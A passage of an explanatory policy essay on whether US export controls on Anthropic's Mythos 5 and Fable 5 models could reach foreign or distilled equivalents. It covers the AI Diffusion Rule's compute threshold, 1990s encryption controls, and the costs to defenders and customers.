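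The order named two products from one company, so any American rival with a similar model could keep selling it until the department sent another letter. On June 18, four members of Congress asked whether other models, including ones with published weights, had the same capability. Their questions appear in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Representative Sam Liccardo's office. Spencer Fane reports that Anthropic tested GPT-5.5 and its own older Claude Opus 4.8 and found that both could reproduce the Amazon results.

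The department has less power over a model built abroad. A product is generally subject to the Export Administration Regulations if it meets one of these tests:

- It is in the United States or originated there. A US product remains covered wherever it goes.
- It is foreign-made but contains enough controlled US content. The usual limit is 25% of the product's value, or 10% for exports to a few heavily sanctioned countries.
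- It is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a plant built with them. The United States has used this test to stop factories in Taiwan from making chips for Huawei.

Software and technology that someone has published without restrictions generally fall outside the regulations altogether.

If a laboratory in Singapore gets a stolen copy of Mythos 5's weights, the copy is still of US origin, and sending it to another country may need a licence. Fine-tuning the copy wouldn't change much, since nearly all its value would still come from Anthropic.

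If the laboratory instead trains a student model on Mythos's answers, the student contains none of the original weights. It is arguably a product of US technology in the everyday sense, but the direct-product rules specify which technologies and products they cover, mostly by classification number. Lutnick had given Mythos no such number, so these rules probably wouldn't cover the student. They would be even less likely to cover a model that the laboratory trained from published papers and its own data.

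The laboratory may have trained on Nvidia chips that are themselves subject to US rules. Controls on a chip don't automatically cover everything people compute with it, just as controls on a machine tool don't automatically cover every part made with it. The government would need a specific rule to extend the chip controls to a model trained on those chips.

By the same reasoning, an order addressed to Anthropic could not restrict Moonshot's Kimi K3. To do that, the government would have to use sanctions or another measure against Moonshot itself.

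### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published on January 15, 2025, did connect chips to models. It created classification 4E091 for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published model, because controlling them would achieve little.

The rule also covered some models that foreign companies trained abroad. If those companies used advanced chips subject to US rules, the model weights could count as a direct product of US technology and need an export licence. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries had broad exceptions.

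| | Letter of June 12, 2026 | AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations |
| Remote use | Treated as needing a licence | Not covered |
| Equivalent built abroad | Not covered | Weights covered in some cases, if closed, above the threshold and trained on covered chips |
| Equivalent with published weights | Not covered | Exempt |
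| Status | Withdrawn June 30, 2026 | Rescission announced May 2025; not enforced |

The department announced on May 13, 2025, that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. Mayer Brown and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, both still describe the rule as unenforced rather than repealed. Export control specialist Chris McGuire made the same point on ChinaTalk, although other commentators often describe the rule as rescinded. A developer can therefore ignore 4E091 for now, but the department could presumably start enforcing it again.

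### What 10²⁶ operations measures

A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train a language model is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Predicting each token takes about two operations per weight, and working out the corrections takes about four more. A model with 500 billion weights, trained on 33 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 10²⁶ operations.

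Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those weights count towards *N*. If a model has a trillion weights but uses 50 billion for each token, training it on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of the threshold, even though the model has twice as many weights as the one above.

In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He also wrote that public estimates of their training compute had usually been too high. A rule based on this threshold would therefore have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, possibly including Fable 5.

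The threshold also becomes less useful over time. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could use about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to match a model that took 10²⁶ two years earlier.

The government could lower the threshold, but a lower threshold would also cover much weaker models. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and that model is far less capable than leading 2026 models that may have used less compute. Compute is still convenient for regulators because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

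President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, instead calls for benchmarks to identify models with advanced hacking abilities, according to HSF Kramer. Benchmarks can identify an equivalent model no matter how its developer trained it, but the government needs access to the model to run them. Under the order, developers provide that access voluntarily, and a foreign rival has little reason to do so.

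### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried before to control software that foreigners could write themselves. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could easily export mass-market products only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, tried enough of them to break one message from Netscape's export browser in about eight days, using some 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so he could not have broken the 128-bit version sold in the United States this way.

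In 1995, Eric Young, a programmer in Australia, used Netscape's published description of its encryption to write his own version with full-strength keys. US export rules didn't cover his code, SSLeay, because he had written it outside the US without American code. SSLeay later became the basis of OpenSSL, which now protects much of the internet.

An export control has less effect if buyers can get a comparable product from another country, a problem export lawyers call foreign availability. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. President Clinton had already declared in a 1996 executive order that exporting American encryption could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed.

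He had a point, because most people used whatever encryption came with their software, so a weak default could help intelligence agencies even if a determined buyer could find something better. But American companies were losing sales, and in January 2000 the government allowed exports of most retail encryption products, whatever their key length, after a technical review. The controls also did lasting harm, because some software continued to support the weakened keys, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could make modern browsers and websites use them.

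In the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind Lutnick's letter, Congress stated that unilateral controls are generally less effective when a product is widely available from foreign sources. Section 4817 requires the government to identify technologies for control through an interagency process that includes public comment, and to consider how those technologies are developing abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the Anthropic order had not gone through interagency review and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

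The comparison with encryption has limits. Young could write SSLeay on an ordinary computer, whereas matching Fable 5 takes many chips, suitable data and a lot of money. Equivalents should therefore take longer to appear and come from fewer places. But once someone publishes an equivalent model's weights, it can spread as easily as SSLeay did.

### Delay, chips and the cost to customers

The strongest reason to restrict a model like Mythos 5 is to give defenders time. HSF Kramer notes that Mythos reportedly found flaws in widely used systems that people had missed for decades. If banks and power companies get such a model three months before hackers get an equivalent, they can repair many of those flaws. A restriction can give them that time even if everyone expects a foreign laboratory to catch up.

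The June 12 order was poorly designed for this purpose because it also took the models away from defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss weakened allies' cyber capabilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Rozenshtein also warned that controls on the weights could lock out foreign employees whom Anthropic needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The June 26 arrangement made more sense because it let organisations that defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 while most people still could not.

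A sudden ban also gives foreign customers a reason to look for other suppliers. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes the message to them as a warning not to build their future on American AI. If they switch to a Chinese or European model, they help pay for the equivalent that the controls are supposed to delay. The eighteen-day ban was probably too short to cause much switching, but companies can't tell how long the next one will last.

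R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as equipment that inspectors can track by serial number. That is too strong as a general rule, because Anthropic cut off access to its own servers within hours. The argument is more convincing when applied to equivalent models that others build. The government can't track what foreign engineers know, but it can try to limit how many advanced chips they get. A chip shortage slows a laboratory whether it is copying Fable or working entirely from its own ideas. Kaplan attributes most of the recent progress in model capabilities to better algorithms, but still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

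Controls on chips also have gaps. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department issued guidance that sales of high-end AI chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China needed a licence. FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), a think-tank policy brief, infers that American firms may have been making such sales for over a year. The guidance let the subsidiaries keep using the chips they had already bought.
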